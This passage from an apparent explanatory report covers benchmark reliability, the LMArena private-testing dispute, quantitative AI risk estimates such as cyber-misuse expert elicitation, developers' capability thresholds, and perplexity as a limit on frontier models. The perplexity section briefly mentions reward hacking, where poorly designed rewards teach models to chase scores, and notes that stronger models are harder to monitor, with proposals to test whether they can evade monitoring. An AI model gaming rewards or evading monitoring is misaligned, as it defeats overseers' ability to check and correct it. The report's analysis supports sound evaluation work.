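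chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A lead of 17 points means winning about 52% of votes, and a lead of 100 points about 64%.

LMArena let developers test unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical, because each score is partly luck. If each score has a standard error of σ, the best score from 10 identical versions will be about 1.5σ too high on average, and the best from 50 about 2.25σ. When the researchers submitted the same model twice, it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine in between.

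In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena said that the two scores for the identical model were within the margin of error. It estimated that 50 private tests would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would disappear as new votes came in. LMArena and *The Leaderboard Illusion* disagree less than they seem to. The identical models had margins of about 21 points either way, so the standard error was about 11 points and the best of 10 scores would have been about 16 points too high. LMArena's estimate implies a standard error of about 5 points, which requires roughly five times as many votes.

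LMArena's criticism of the paper's simulation of private testing was stronger, because the researchers chose how much the versions varied. The paper also reports the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

Collecting new votes removes the effect of luck but not any real difference between versions. LMArena considers keeping that difference a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the version that visitors prefer may not be the best for other uses. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with more Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena correctly objected that this doesn't show a gain on the Arena itself, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a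 language model as judge. The experiment is still evidence that developers can train for Arena-style requests without making a model much better in general.

The two sides also disagreed about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and inferred that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena said its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit versions if there was capacity. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the Arena, and LMArena was defending its product.

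Training on the test questions is harder to detect. *Position: Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* (2025) notes that most developers don't publish how much test material their models were trained on, and that outsiders can't measure it without the training data. The ImageNet result is not very reassuring here, because those researchers had reused test images to compare and tune models, which does much less damage than training on them.

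### What a reliable convention needs

A convention is safest when people use it only to compare models. *Benchmark^2* (2026) selected about 35% of the questions in a group of benchmarks for their quality, and the ranking of models barely changed (τ = 0.93). But the leading model's average score rose from 69.1% to 92.3%, which would turn a fail into a pass if the pass mark were 80%.

The gap between two models' scores also has to be large enough. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) cut five benchmarks to half their questions, chosen by how differently model families performed on them. The overall order changed little, with τ between 0.90 and 0.95. But among pairs from different developers that had been within one point of each other, 31% to 47% changed places, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German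 public sector, recommends reading rankings as broad tiers. In its test of three prompts on a summarisation task, models in the middle often changed places, but the top and bottom groups stayed apart.

Buyers need a mix of questions close to their own use, even if the overall ranking looks stable. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) repeatedly drew sets of 1,000 questions in different proportions. The leaderboard could keep its overall structure while some pairs of models swapped places and the model to choose changed. If buyers want to know which model will adapt best to a new task, Zhang and colleagues' results favour comparing models after equal preparation.

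Finally, a developer's published score shouldn't be the best of an unknown number of attempts. Singh and colleagues proposed making every score permanent and limiting each developer to about three private versions at a time. LMArena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes. That would remove most of the luck involved in choosing the highest-scoring version. A benchmark with fixed questions receives no new votes, so its makers would have to retest the released version on questions they had held back.

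## Turning a benchmark score into an estimate of risk

A reliable ranking can show a hospital which chatbot is the safest on the market, but not whether that chatbot is safe enough. Engineers who design aircraft and nuclear reactors have to establish that a design is safe enough before anyone uses it. As with Safety Integrity Levels, they set stricter targets for more harmful failures, then use those targets to work out how reliable each part must be.

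### Targets in aviation and nuclear power

The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely happen less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one failure in 114,155 aircraft-years. Nobody can test a new aircraft for that long, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of its parts. In a fault tree, they start from the accident and trace back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In an event tree, they start from a single fault, such as a loss of coolant, and follow what happens if each safety system works or fails. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) dates the first large-scale use of both methods to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975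 Reactor Safety Study.

If an aircraft crashes only when two systems fail in the same hour, and each system independently fails once in 100,000 hours, both fail together once in 10 billion hours. That is ten times better than the target of once in a billion hours. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both systems, such as a fire, they fail together about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times worse than the target.

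Jackson and colleagues doubt that these methods suit AI without large changes, because the methods require engineers to list in advance how a system can fail. People can use a language model for almost anything, and its mistakes may look like good answers. Dobbe raises a related objection, that AI failures come more from how people, institutions and software interact than from components that break at random. Yu and colleagues reply that this is also true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers use risk estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the main sources of danger, and then add safety margins. This reply is a good defence of rough estimates, but a weaker one of a target like one in a billion, which helps only engineers who know the failure rates of their components well.

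### Harmful answers per thousand queries

Yu and colleagues begin with two of the three parts of deployment risk, failure rate and prevalence:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The paper's refusal rates are for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, and come from a safety benchmark called AIR 2024. The prevalences come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries. The last column applies the formula to the refusal rates and prevalences in the paper's table.

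| Category | Refusal rate | Such queries per 1,000 | Printed result per 1,000 | Recalculated result per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.5 | about 0.01 | 0.011 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1.4 | about 0.07 | 0.069 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7.9 | about 11.5 | 1.5 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59.3 | about 1.2 | 9.0 |

The formula gives about 1.5 per thousand queries for violence and 9.0 for sexual content, which doesn't match the printed results. Yu and colleagues seem to have swapped the two categories. In their appendix, the refusal rate is 80.6% for sexual content and 84.8% for violence, and the results are 11.5 per thousand for sexual content and 1.2 for violence. With either set of refusal rates, the model would answer at least five times as many sexual requests as violent ones, but the printed table shows the reverse.

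Weighting by prevalence can also change how models compare. When the four categories count equally, Llama 3 8B refused about 83% of the requests and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with its safety filter off, about 82%. But Gemini refused fewer of the sexual requests, which are by far the most common. The appendix's figures add up to about 14 harmful answers per thousand queries for Llama and 20 for Gemini.

These estimates are rough. Yu and colleagues warn that WildChat is not a representative sample of users. The formula also counts AIR 2024's middle grade, which is for ambiguous answers, as a failure. And its prompts are requests a model should refuse, while many real queries with sexual content may be milder.

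The frequencies also leave out severity. By the appendix's figures, sexual content gets through about 1,000 times as often as self-harm content. Self-harm content would still be the greater danger if one answer containing it did more than 1,000 times as much harm, which is conceivable if it could contribute to a death.

### What copyright failures might cost

To include severity, Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright failures might cost a chatbot's operator in a year. They use the failure rate of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on the copyright requests in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests used to test safeguards. The right-hand column shows the running total after each factor.

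| Step | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Queries a year | 1,000 daily users, about 10 queries each | about 3.6 million |
| Queries that try to get around safeguards | about 1% | 36,000 |
| Copyright failures | 0.6% | 216 |
| Failures that lead to a lawsuit or payment | about 0.2% | 0.43 |
| Cost | $31,591 each | about $13,600 |

Yu and colleagues round each factor to a power of ten, or half a power, and arrive at about $10,000. They offer the figure as an illustration, not a prediction, and its inputs are rough. Nobody knows what share of attempts to get around safeguards concern copyright, so they count every attempt. This raises the estimate, while leaving out ordinary requests for protected text lowers it. They estimate the chance of a lawsuit by dividing the 3,944 federal copyright cases filed in a year by about 2 million takedown notices, which gives 0.2%. That is likely to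 be too high, because most chatbot failures would probably never lead to a notice.

The cost per case has a mathematical problem. The $31,591 is the average of 202 court awards on a logarithmic scale, which gives the largest awards little weight, but an expected cost requires the ordinary average. Yu and colleagues put the points two standard deviations below and above their average at $345 and $2.9 million. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, then

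ordinary average = 31,591 × e^(σ²/2), with σ ≈ 2.26

which is about $400,000. The expected cost then rises to about $175,000 a year, although the chatbot and its benchmark score are the same.

Halving the failure rate would halve the expected harm, but growing from a thousand daily users to a million would multiply it by a thousand.

### Equal failure rates, unequal burdens

The number of users also dominates the third calculation by Yu and colleagues, a small benchmark of mental-health conversations with American teenagers. They estimate a monthly burden for each chatbot:

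burden = monthly conversations × average of (severity × shortfall in quality)

The calculation starts from an estimate that 5.4 million American teenagers have used generative AI for mental-health advice, and combines it with each platform's share of users and with survey data on how common each problem is. Severity runs from 0 to 1, and the shortfall is an average over five aspects of a good counsellor's response. The table gives the results for suicide attempts that cause injury. The last column is the burden divided by the number of conversations.

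| Model | Platform share | Responses below "Good" | Monthly conversations | Burden | Burden per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 12.5% | 46,200 | 15,900 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 10% | 9.7% | 14,000 | 7,700 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 12.5% | 2,300 | 1,200 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 fall below the standard equally often, but the estimated burden is about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol because it has about 20 times as many of these conversations, with a smaller burden in each. On these figures, the total burden would rise by about half if all its users moved to Claude Sonnet 5. A public health agency deciding which product to examine first should look at the total burden, while a parent choosing a chatbot for one teenager should look at the burden per conversation.

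The burden in the Gemini row is too high for its 10% share. In proportion to the other rows, that share would give about 7,800 conversations and a burden of about 4,300, which is less than four times Claude's burden, not more than six times as the row has it. The quality ratings are also uncertain, because a language model graded all the responses and exactly matched an expert's rating on only 77% of a sample of 30. Yu and colleagues stress that the burden is not a count of teenagers harmed.

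### Experts disagree about what a solved task means

For misuse, the number of users matters less than how much a model would help an attacker. SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, asked experts to estimate this from benchmark results. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot study, which used Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity puzzles, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it.

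In the scenario, a criminal group attacks a large company. The experts estimated the group's chance of success at one step, preparing and installing malicious software, which professional forecasters had put at 25% without AI. The researchers showed the experts five puzzles, ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours, and asked for each how likely the criminals would be to succeed with a model that could solve nothing harder. The experts wrote down an estimate, discussed it in one of two groups and then revised it.

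Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time raised the chance to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The upper range is wide mainly because the groups disagreed. Averaging the final estimates in the raw data gives:

| Fastest human time for the hardest puzzle solved | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
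| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real attacks are messier than puzzles and that few criminals know how to use a model well. For the 244-minute puzzle, the mean of all five remaining estimates is 48%, but no expert's estimate was between 33% and 55%. Discussion narrowed the differences within each group but not the gap between them, because the groups talked separately.

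The sample was also very small. The researchers invited 20 experts, but only seven took part throughout, and the researchers discarded answers from two who had misunderstood the question. Some participants felt drawn to raise their estimate for each new puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. The experts had only 15 minutes per puzzle. The most useful result is the source of the disagreement. More puzzles of the same kind would not resolve it, but experiments comparing people's work with and without a model's help could, and Murray and colleagues recommend them.

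### From one step to a year's damage

In December 2025, SaferAI published a method for whole scenarios, which multiplies four factors:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Analysts first estimate every factor without AI, using past incidents and expert advice. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if a model could solve a particular benchmark task, giving a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range. A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and multiplies them to produce a range for the total damage.

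Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They approached 43 experts, nine of whom made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates twice, over weeks or months. For the other scenarios, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI.

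The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. One expert ignored the starting value and gave a figure three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every task. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they should if they take their colleagues' views seriously. The correlation between this distance and the width of the range averaged 0.38 and ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some of them were probably overconfident or underconfident.

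On the ransomware scenario, the personas' and humans' probabilities were within 6% of each other on average, but the personas' quantities were up to 70% lower. Such gaps grow when the quantities are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack were all 70% lower, the total would be about 1/37 as large (0.3³ = 0.027). In some of the study's comparisons, the humans' estimated increase in total risk was more than ten times the personas'. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

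The researchers ran some validation tests. In one, they gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review, three of which they had secretly falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. In other tests, the personas' estimates tracked the difficulty of the puzzles, responded sensibly to changes in attackers' skill and defenders' strength, and resembled those of one of the two groups in the pilot. When the researchers based the same estimates on two different benchmarks, the results differed by at most 3.6 percentage points.

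In the fuller study, however, the personas sometimes estimated less risk from a model that could solve a harder task, even though they were told in the prompt that it could also solve all the easier ones. In two scenarios, this approach produced a lower estimate of total risk with AI than without it, partly because the personas gave narrower ranges than the starting estimates had.

None of these tests compares an estimate with the damage that later occurred. That comparison would be the best evidence, but records of attacks seldom show whether AI was involved. People could at least notice if the estimates were wrong. If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and national figures hardly change, its makers have to revise it, whereas a forecast of "significant" harm could be consistent with almost any outcome.

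The method also probably underestimates rare disasters, because its ranges describe uncertainty about average damage, not the spread between ordinary attacks and the worst ones. It treats some factors as independent when they probably aren't, since a higher chance of success should attract more attackers. Jackson and colleagues point out that checking every such link quickly gets harder as a model includes more factors. Going from five factors to ten raises the number of pairs that might be related from ten to 45.

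### Pass marks in developers' safety frameworks

AI developers rarely use estimates like these to decide when a model needs stronger protections. Sixteen of them signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published safety frameworks built on capability thresholds. If tests suggest that a model has reached a dangerous capability level, the company must add safeguards or pause. Companies usually draw the signs of danger from a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how, but they set the level that triggers action mostly by judgement. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues still described the thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capability. Their example is "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon, which identifies a real danger but doesn't define how much help is too much. Several of these researchers develop quantitative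 risk models, so they have a stake in this criticism, but readers can check it against the wording they quote.

Some thresholds are numerical. According to SmarterX, Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of progress, and its policy has a cost threshold of a factor of five for models that fully replace its research staff. A doubled rate of progress is closer to a real-world effect than a benchmark score is, but it still doesn't measure the amount of harm. A threat model would have to include a reason why danger becomes unacceptable at a factor of 2 instead of 1.5 or 3.

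Lawmakers have begun to define limits in terms of harm. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Somebody then has to connect the billion dollars to a test result, and SaferAI's pilot shows what that would involve. Assume that 2,000 attacks a year reach the step the experts considered, and that each success there costs $2 million. These numbers are invented. At the 25% success rate without AI, the damage is $1 billion a year. If a regulator allowed it to rise to $1.5 billion, the highest acceptable success rate would be

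1.5 billion / (2,000 × 2 million) = 37.5%

Group A's estimates put a model that solves the 42-minute puzzle over the limit, while group B's put even a model that solves the 244-minute puzzle under it. The regulator therefore would not know where to set the pass mark, even if it were derived entirely from harm.

The best argument for capability thresholds is that a developer can test a model within days, without knowing how many attackers exist, and can act before any harm has occurred. Murray and colleagues object that a developer who never estimates the risk can't show how much a safeguard reduces it or whether the safeguard is enough.

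### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits

OpenAI has proposed a much simpler quantity for common limits on the most advanced models. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of November 30, 2026, the company suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

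loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Loss is appealing partly because developers already measure it during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and published the company's loss figures in reply to OpenAI's.

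But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, gives figures that Kaplan compared for OpenAI's models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
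| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A minimum loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure, and that limiting only pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue scores instead of the intended goal. thezvi makes a similar point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, using OpenAI's figures, in which GPT-5.2 differs little from GPT-4, a model almost three years older. The measure has since become more informative because later OpenAI models improved substantially in pretraining.

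Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. If one model splits a sentence into 12 tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2. If another splits the same sentence into 6 tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, even though both give the whole sentence a probability of 1 in 4,096. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but the companies would also need to test on the same text, and none of their models could have been trained on it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures. It also says that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning.

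Neither company wants to rely on perplexity alone, so their positions are closer than the dispute suggests. Kaplan would add capability tests after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors working inside the companies, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor.

OpenAI has not named a number for the first limit. Whatever number the companies chose, perplexity would not show which harms become possible below it. The condition for going further depends more on deployment risk. OpenAI suggests that developers should first have to show that they can monitor their models, because stronger models have become harder to monitor. This arrangement resembles a speed limit, which is easy to enforce even though the danger of a given speed depends on the road. It would work only as long as lower perplexity goes with greater danger,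 and o3 and GPT-4.5 give reason to doubt that it does.

### Whether the guesswork has only moved

A sceptic could object that risk estimates replace one arbitrary choice, the pass mark, with several, because somebody still has to choose a prevalence, a severity and a panel of experts. The examples support this objection, since a different kind of average raised the copyright estimate thirteenfold and the two groups in SaferAI's pilot would have set very different pass marks.

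Errors also build up. If each of five factors could be wrong by a factor of 3, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about

3^√5 ≈ 12

If all five errors are threefold and go in the same direction, the combined error is a factor of 3⁵, or 243. A result in dollars may then look far more exact than it is, and a company that wants to release a model can choose the favourable end of every range.

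However, a plain failure rate that leaves the factors out still makes assumptions about them. It treats the mix of prompts as the mix of real requests and every failure as equally severe. In a risk estimate, these assumptions have to be written down, so a critic can replace one and recalculate. This is how readers can find the mistakes in the tables by Yu and colleagues.

Many decisions can be made without an exact total. An operator can often tell which of two safeguards prevents more harm, because most of the uncertain factors are the same for both and cancel out. When comparing sexual and violent content, prevalence matters so much that even large errors in the refusal rates wouldn't change which is more common. Broad bands can also be enough. In Wisakanto and colleagues' framework, which Jackson and colleagues describe, assessors assign each risk to a band instead of calculating a precise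 probability. If the decision changes within the plausible range, as it did between groups A and B, the result to report is the range and the disagreement behind it.

Some of the three inputs are easier to improve than others. Companies could measure prevalence from their own records of what users ask, and let auditors check the figures without publishing anyone's conversations. Severity will remain partly a moral judgement, but people can state the value they chose and test how the estimate changes with other values, as with the cost ratio of a message filter. Expert opinion about attacks that have never happened is the weakest input, and it matters most in cases where people don't want to wait for better data.

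## How to audit a benchmark

Any flaw in a benchmark carries over into a risk estimate based on its failure rate. Before relying on that rate, a hospital or regulator can audit the benchmark by checking how its makers produced the score and what conclusions the score supports. Auditors need several methods because a score can be misleading in several ways. For instance, a precise score may be irrelevant to the hospital's patients, or the score may be inflated because models have seen the answers. Some methods need only the published documentation, while others require new test runs or records of real use.

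### Is the construct defined and covered?

Bean and colleagues turned their review into a checklist for benchmark makers, as did Yu and colleagues. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science set out steps for evaluators who use a test someone else built. Evaluators first write down why they are testing. They then define the construct precisely enough to measure it, state what the definition leaves out, and look for component skills that need separate scores. Every task and metric needs a reason that connects it to the definition.

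Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a chatbot gives correct doses of common drugs, and finds a benchmark of 500 dosing questions. The auditor sorts them by kind and counts 380 on tablets for adults, 110 on injections and 10 on doses for children. (These numbers are invented.) Even if a model answers all ten children's questions correctly, its true failure rate on such questions could be as high as

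1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

at 95% confidence. The auditor would also want to separate knowledge from arithmetic. A model that knows the dose per kilogram but multiplies wrongly needs a calculator, while one that doesn't know the dose needs a reference book.

The international network also wants evaluators to justify using automatic grading and to check automatic grades against human grades on a representative sample.

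A checklist is easy to apply, but it works better for finding missing reasons than bad ones. For example, a team can clearly define the wrong construct, and it takes someone who knows the subject to notice.

### Does the score survive reasonable changes of setting?

The auditor reruns the benchmark with settings that other careful evaluators might have chosen. Nine settings with two options each already give 2⁹ = 512 versions of the test. Changing one setting at a time takes only ten runs, including the original, but misses problems that arise from combinations. For example, a tight limit on response length may do no harm until the prompt also tells the model to reason step by step. In a random sample of 30 versions, about a quarter would combine those two options, so the auditor would almost certainly see the problem.

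The auditor should choose which settings to test before seeing any results. Otherwise the auditor can easily stop while the score still looks stable, or continue until it changes. The international network describes preregistration as best practice. In preregistration, evaluators write and approve their plan before they start testing a model.

The network suggests that evaluators who tune their prompts use 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and keep 20% to 30% for the final score. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions usually matters more. On GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, this split would leave 40 to 59 for the final score. For a model that gets 75% right, the margin of error would grow from 6 points to between 11 and 13.

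Auditors should also read some raw responses from the worst runs, to catch breakdowns like those in the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues. A score that stays stable under every change can still be wrong, because all the versions share the same questions and recorded answers.

### Does it predict an outcome outside the test?

The most direct evidence comes from comparing benchmark scores with an outcome that people care about, such as how often a pharmacist has to correct a chatbot's doses. The auditor collects both measures for several chatbots and calculates the correlation. With few chatbots, the result is very uncertain. A correlation of 0.6 among eight chatbots has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to 0.92. With 30 chatbots, the interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.79, but few hospitals will ever use that many.

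Comparing individual tasks gives more data, as in METR's study of software maintainers reviewing AI-written fixes. But outcome data usually arrive late, when developers may already have replaced the model. They also tend to cover only systems that scored well enough for somebody to use them, which narrows the range of scores and can hide a real relationship between scores and outcomes.

### Do related tests agree?

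When nobody has outcome data, an auditor can at least check whether several tests of the same ability agree. Psychologists do this with latent factor models, which treat each score as a noisy sign of an ability that nobody can observe directly. In the simplest version, with scores measured from their average,

score of model i on test j = (weight of test j × ability of model i) + error

If three mathematics tests have large weights on one ability and a vocabulary test has a small one, the mathematics tests probably share something beyond general strength.

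Larger language models tend to do better at almost everything, so the "ability" that the method finds may be little more than size, much as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies rise together because both increase with age. Kearns (2025) examined this problem in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, using results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Computer scientists had an alternative method based on scaling laws, which predict performance from size, but it ignored measurement error, and the abilities it found fitted the particular benchmarks too closely.

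Kearns combined the two approaches by using a model's size to help predict its abilities, and its abilities to predict its scores, with an allowance for error. The combined model fitted the data better than the ordinary factor model and removed a dominant factor that appeared to stand for size. It also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law method. These results are another reason to be cautious about the single component that seemed to explain nearly all the variation in the cybersecurity audit, since those ten models also differed in size.

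The combined model requires the size of each AI model, which many companies keep secret. Tests can also agree for bad reasons, such as when two multiple-choice tests rank models alike because both reward skill at eliminating implausible answers.

### How uncertain is the score?

Evaluators often report one accuracy figure without stating which of two quantities it estimates. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced the publication NIST AI 800-3 in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The two have different margins of error:

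benchmark accuracy: 1.96 × √(w / (K × n))

generalized accuracy: 1.96 × √((b + w/K) / n)

Here n is the number of questions and K the number of times the model answers each one. The term w is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question, and b is the variance in the model's chance of success across questions.

Suppose a model scores 83% on each of two 100-question tests. On the first test, it always gets the same 83 questions right. On the second, it has an 83% chance of getting each question right.

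| Margin of error | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy, 1 run | none | ±7.4 points |
| Benchmark accuracy, 10 runs | none | ±2.3 points |
| Generalized accuracy, 1 run | ±7.4 points | ±7.4 points |
| Generalized accuracy, 10 runs | ±7.4 points | ±2.3 points |

More runs help only on the second test, while the first needs more questions. NIST found a milder version of this contrast in two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. Models averaged about 83% on both. On word problems about tables of penguins, results were fairly consistent across attempts at the same question, but some questions were much harder than others. On questions about whether an argument was valid, results varied less between questions and more between attempts at the same question.

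To separate these sources of variation, NIST used generalized linear mixed models. A simple one has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

where p is the chance of a correct answer and the difficulties follow a bell curve. Because all the models answer the same questions, each model's results help to estimate the difficulties. NIST applied the method to 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual knowledge test. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave accuracy estimates similar to those from plain averages, but with narrower confidence intervals for generalized accuracy. Some pairs of models may differ reliably on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population, so an evaluator who doesn't choose between the two quantities could report a lead that would disappear on new questions.

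The estimated difficulties can also help auditors find bad questions. On GPQA-Diamond, they were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for models than for people, or that the labels may be wrong even for people.

Mixed models need more assumptions than a plain average, though evaluators can check some of them against the data. The larger problem is that "similar questions" has no clear meaning for a convenience sample. Margins of error of this kind also don't account for wrong recorded answers or for models trained on the questions.

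### How well was it built and kept up?

In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria drawn from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. The criteria include whether domain experts took part, whether the scoring code is available and whether the makers list a contact person. The researchers gave each benchmark 0, 5, 10 or 15 points per criterion and considered an average of 10 reasonably good. At least two of them reviewed each benchmark and agreed on the final scores.

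| Stage | Average score out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Design | 10.7 |
| Documentation | 10.1 |
| Maintenance | 9.7 |
| Implementation | 6.1 |

Implementation was the weakest stage, largely because outsiders could not easily repeat the results. Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no script for reproducing the scores in the original paper, and another four had a script for only some of the scores. MMLU had the lowest overall score, at 5.5, while GPQA had 11.0. Developers reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

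All the criteria count equally, so naming a contact person earns as much as involving domain experts. Reuel and colleagues accept that benchmark makers could raise their scores by meeting the easy criteria, but argue that even this would improve the benchmarks. None of the 14 design criteria covers thresholds or the consequences of errors, although one covers whether the choice of metric was informed. Reuel and colleagues also left construct validity out of the scoring because judging it would require experts in each benchmark's subject. A benchmark with a high score is therefore well made and usable, but may still measure the wrong thing.

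### What could make it mislead a user?

BenchRisk, a scoring system that McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, built on a NIST method for managing risk, starts from the ways a benchmark can give somebody bad information for a decision. They studied 26 benchmarks and listed 57 such failure modes, along with 196 mitigations that make a failure less likely or less serious. Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1 and an initial likelihood of 1. A benchmark earns points for the risk it removes:

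points = (severity × likelihood before mitigation) − (severity × likelihood after mitigation)

For example, one failure mode is that developers can run the benchmark as often as they like and tune their models to it. Its severity is 0.8. Restricting access cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the benchmark earns 0.8 − (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.56 points. The effects of several mitigations multiply, so two that each halve the likelihood reduce it to a quarter. The auditor then adds up the points for each of five dimensions and converts each total to a scale from 0 to 100.

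| Dimension | AILuminate | GPQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longevity | 75 | 5 | 11 |
| Correctness | 77 | 70 | 36 |
| Comprehensiveness | 51 | 42 | 50 |
| Consistency | 81 | 36 | 62 |
| Intelligibility | 86 | 60 | 39 |
| Mean | 74 | 43 | 40 |

GPQA scored twice as high as MMLU on BetterBench, but the two scored nearly the same on BenchRisk. McGregor and colleagues found no significant relationship between the two scoring systems. One reason is that they can reward opposite choices. A benchmark that publishes its test questions gains points for reproducibility on BetterBench but loses points for longevity on BenchRisk. A researcher could reasonably care more about reproducibility, and a hospital more about longevity.

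Comprehensiveness was among the weakest dimensions. For 16 of the 26 benchmarks, the task definition was too broad for any set of questions to cover, and the makers had done nothing about it. They could fix this by narrowing what they claim the benchmark measures, without writing any new questions.

"Risk" in BenchRisk means risk to the benchmark's usefulness. Severity describes how much a failure would reduce that usefulness, so it stays the same whether the user is choosing a chatbot for a game or for a hospital ward. A company would have to add its own estimate of the harm from a wrong decision.

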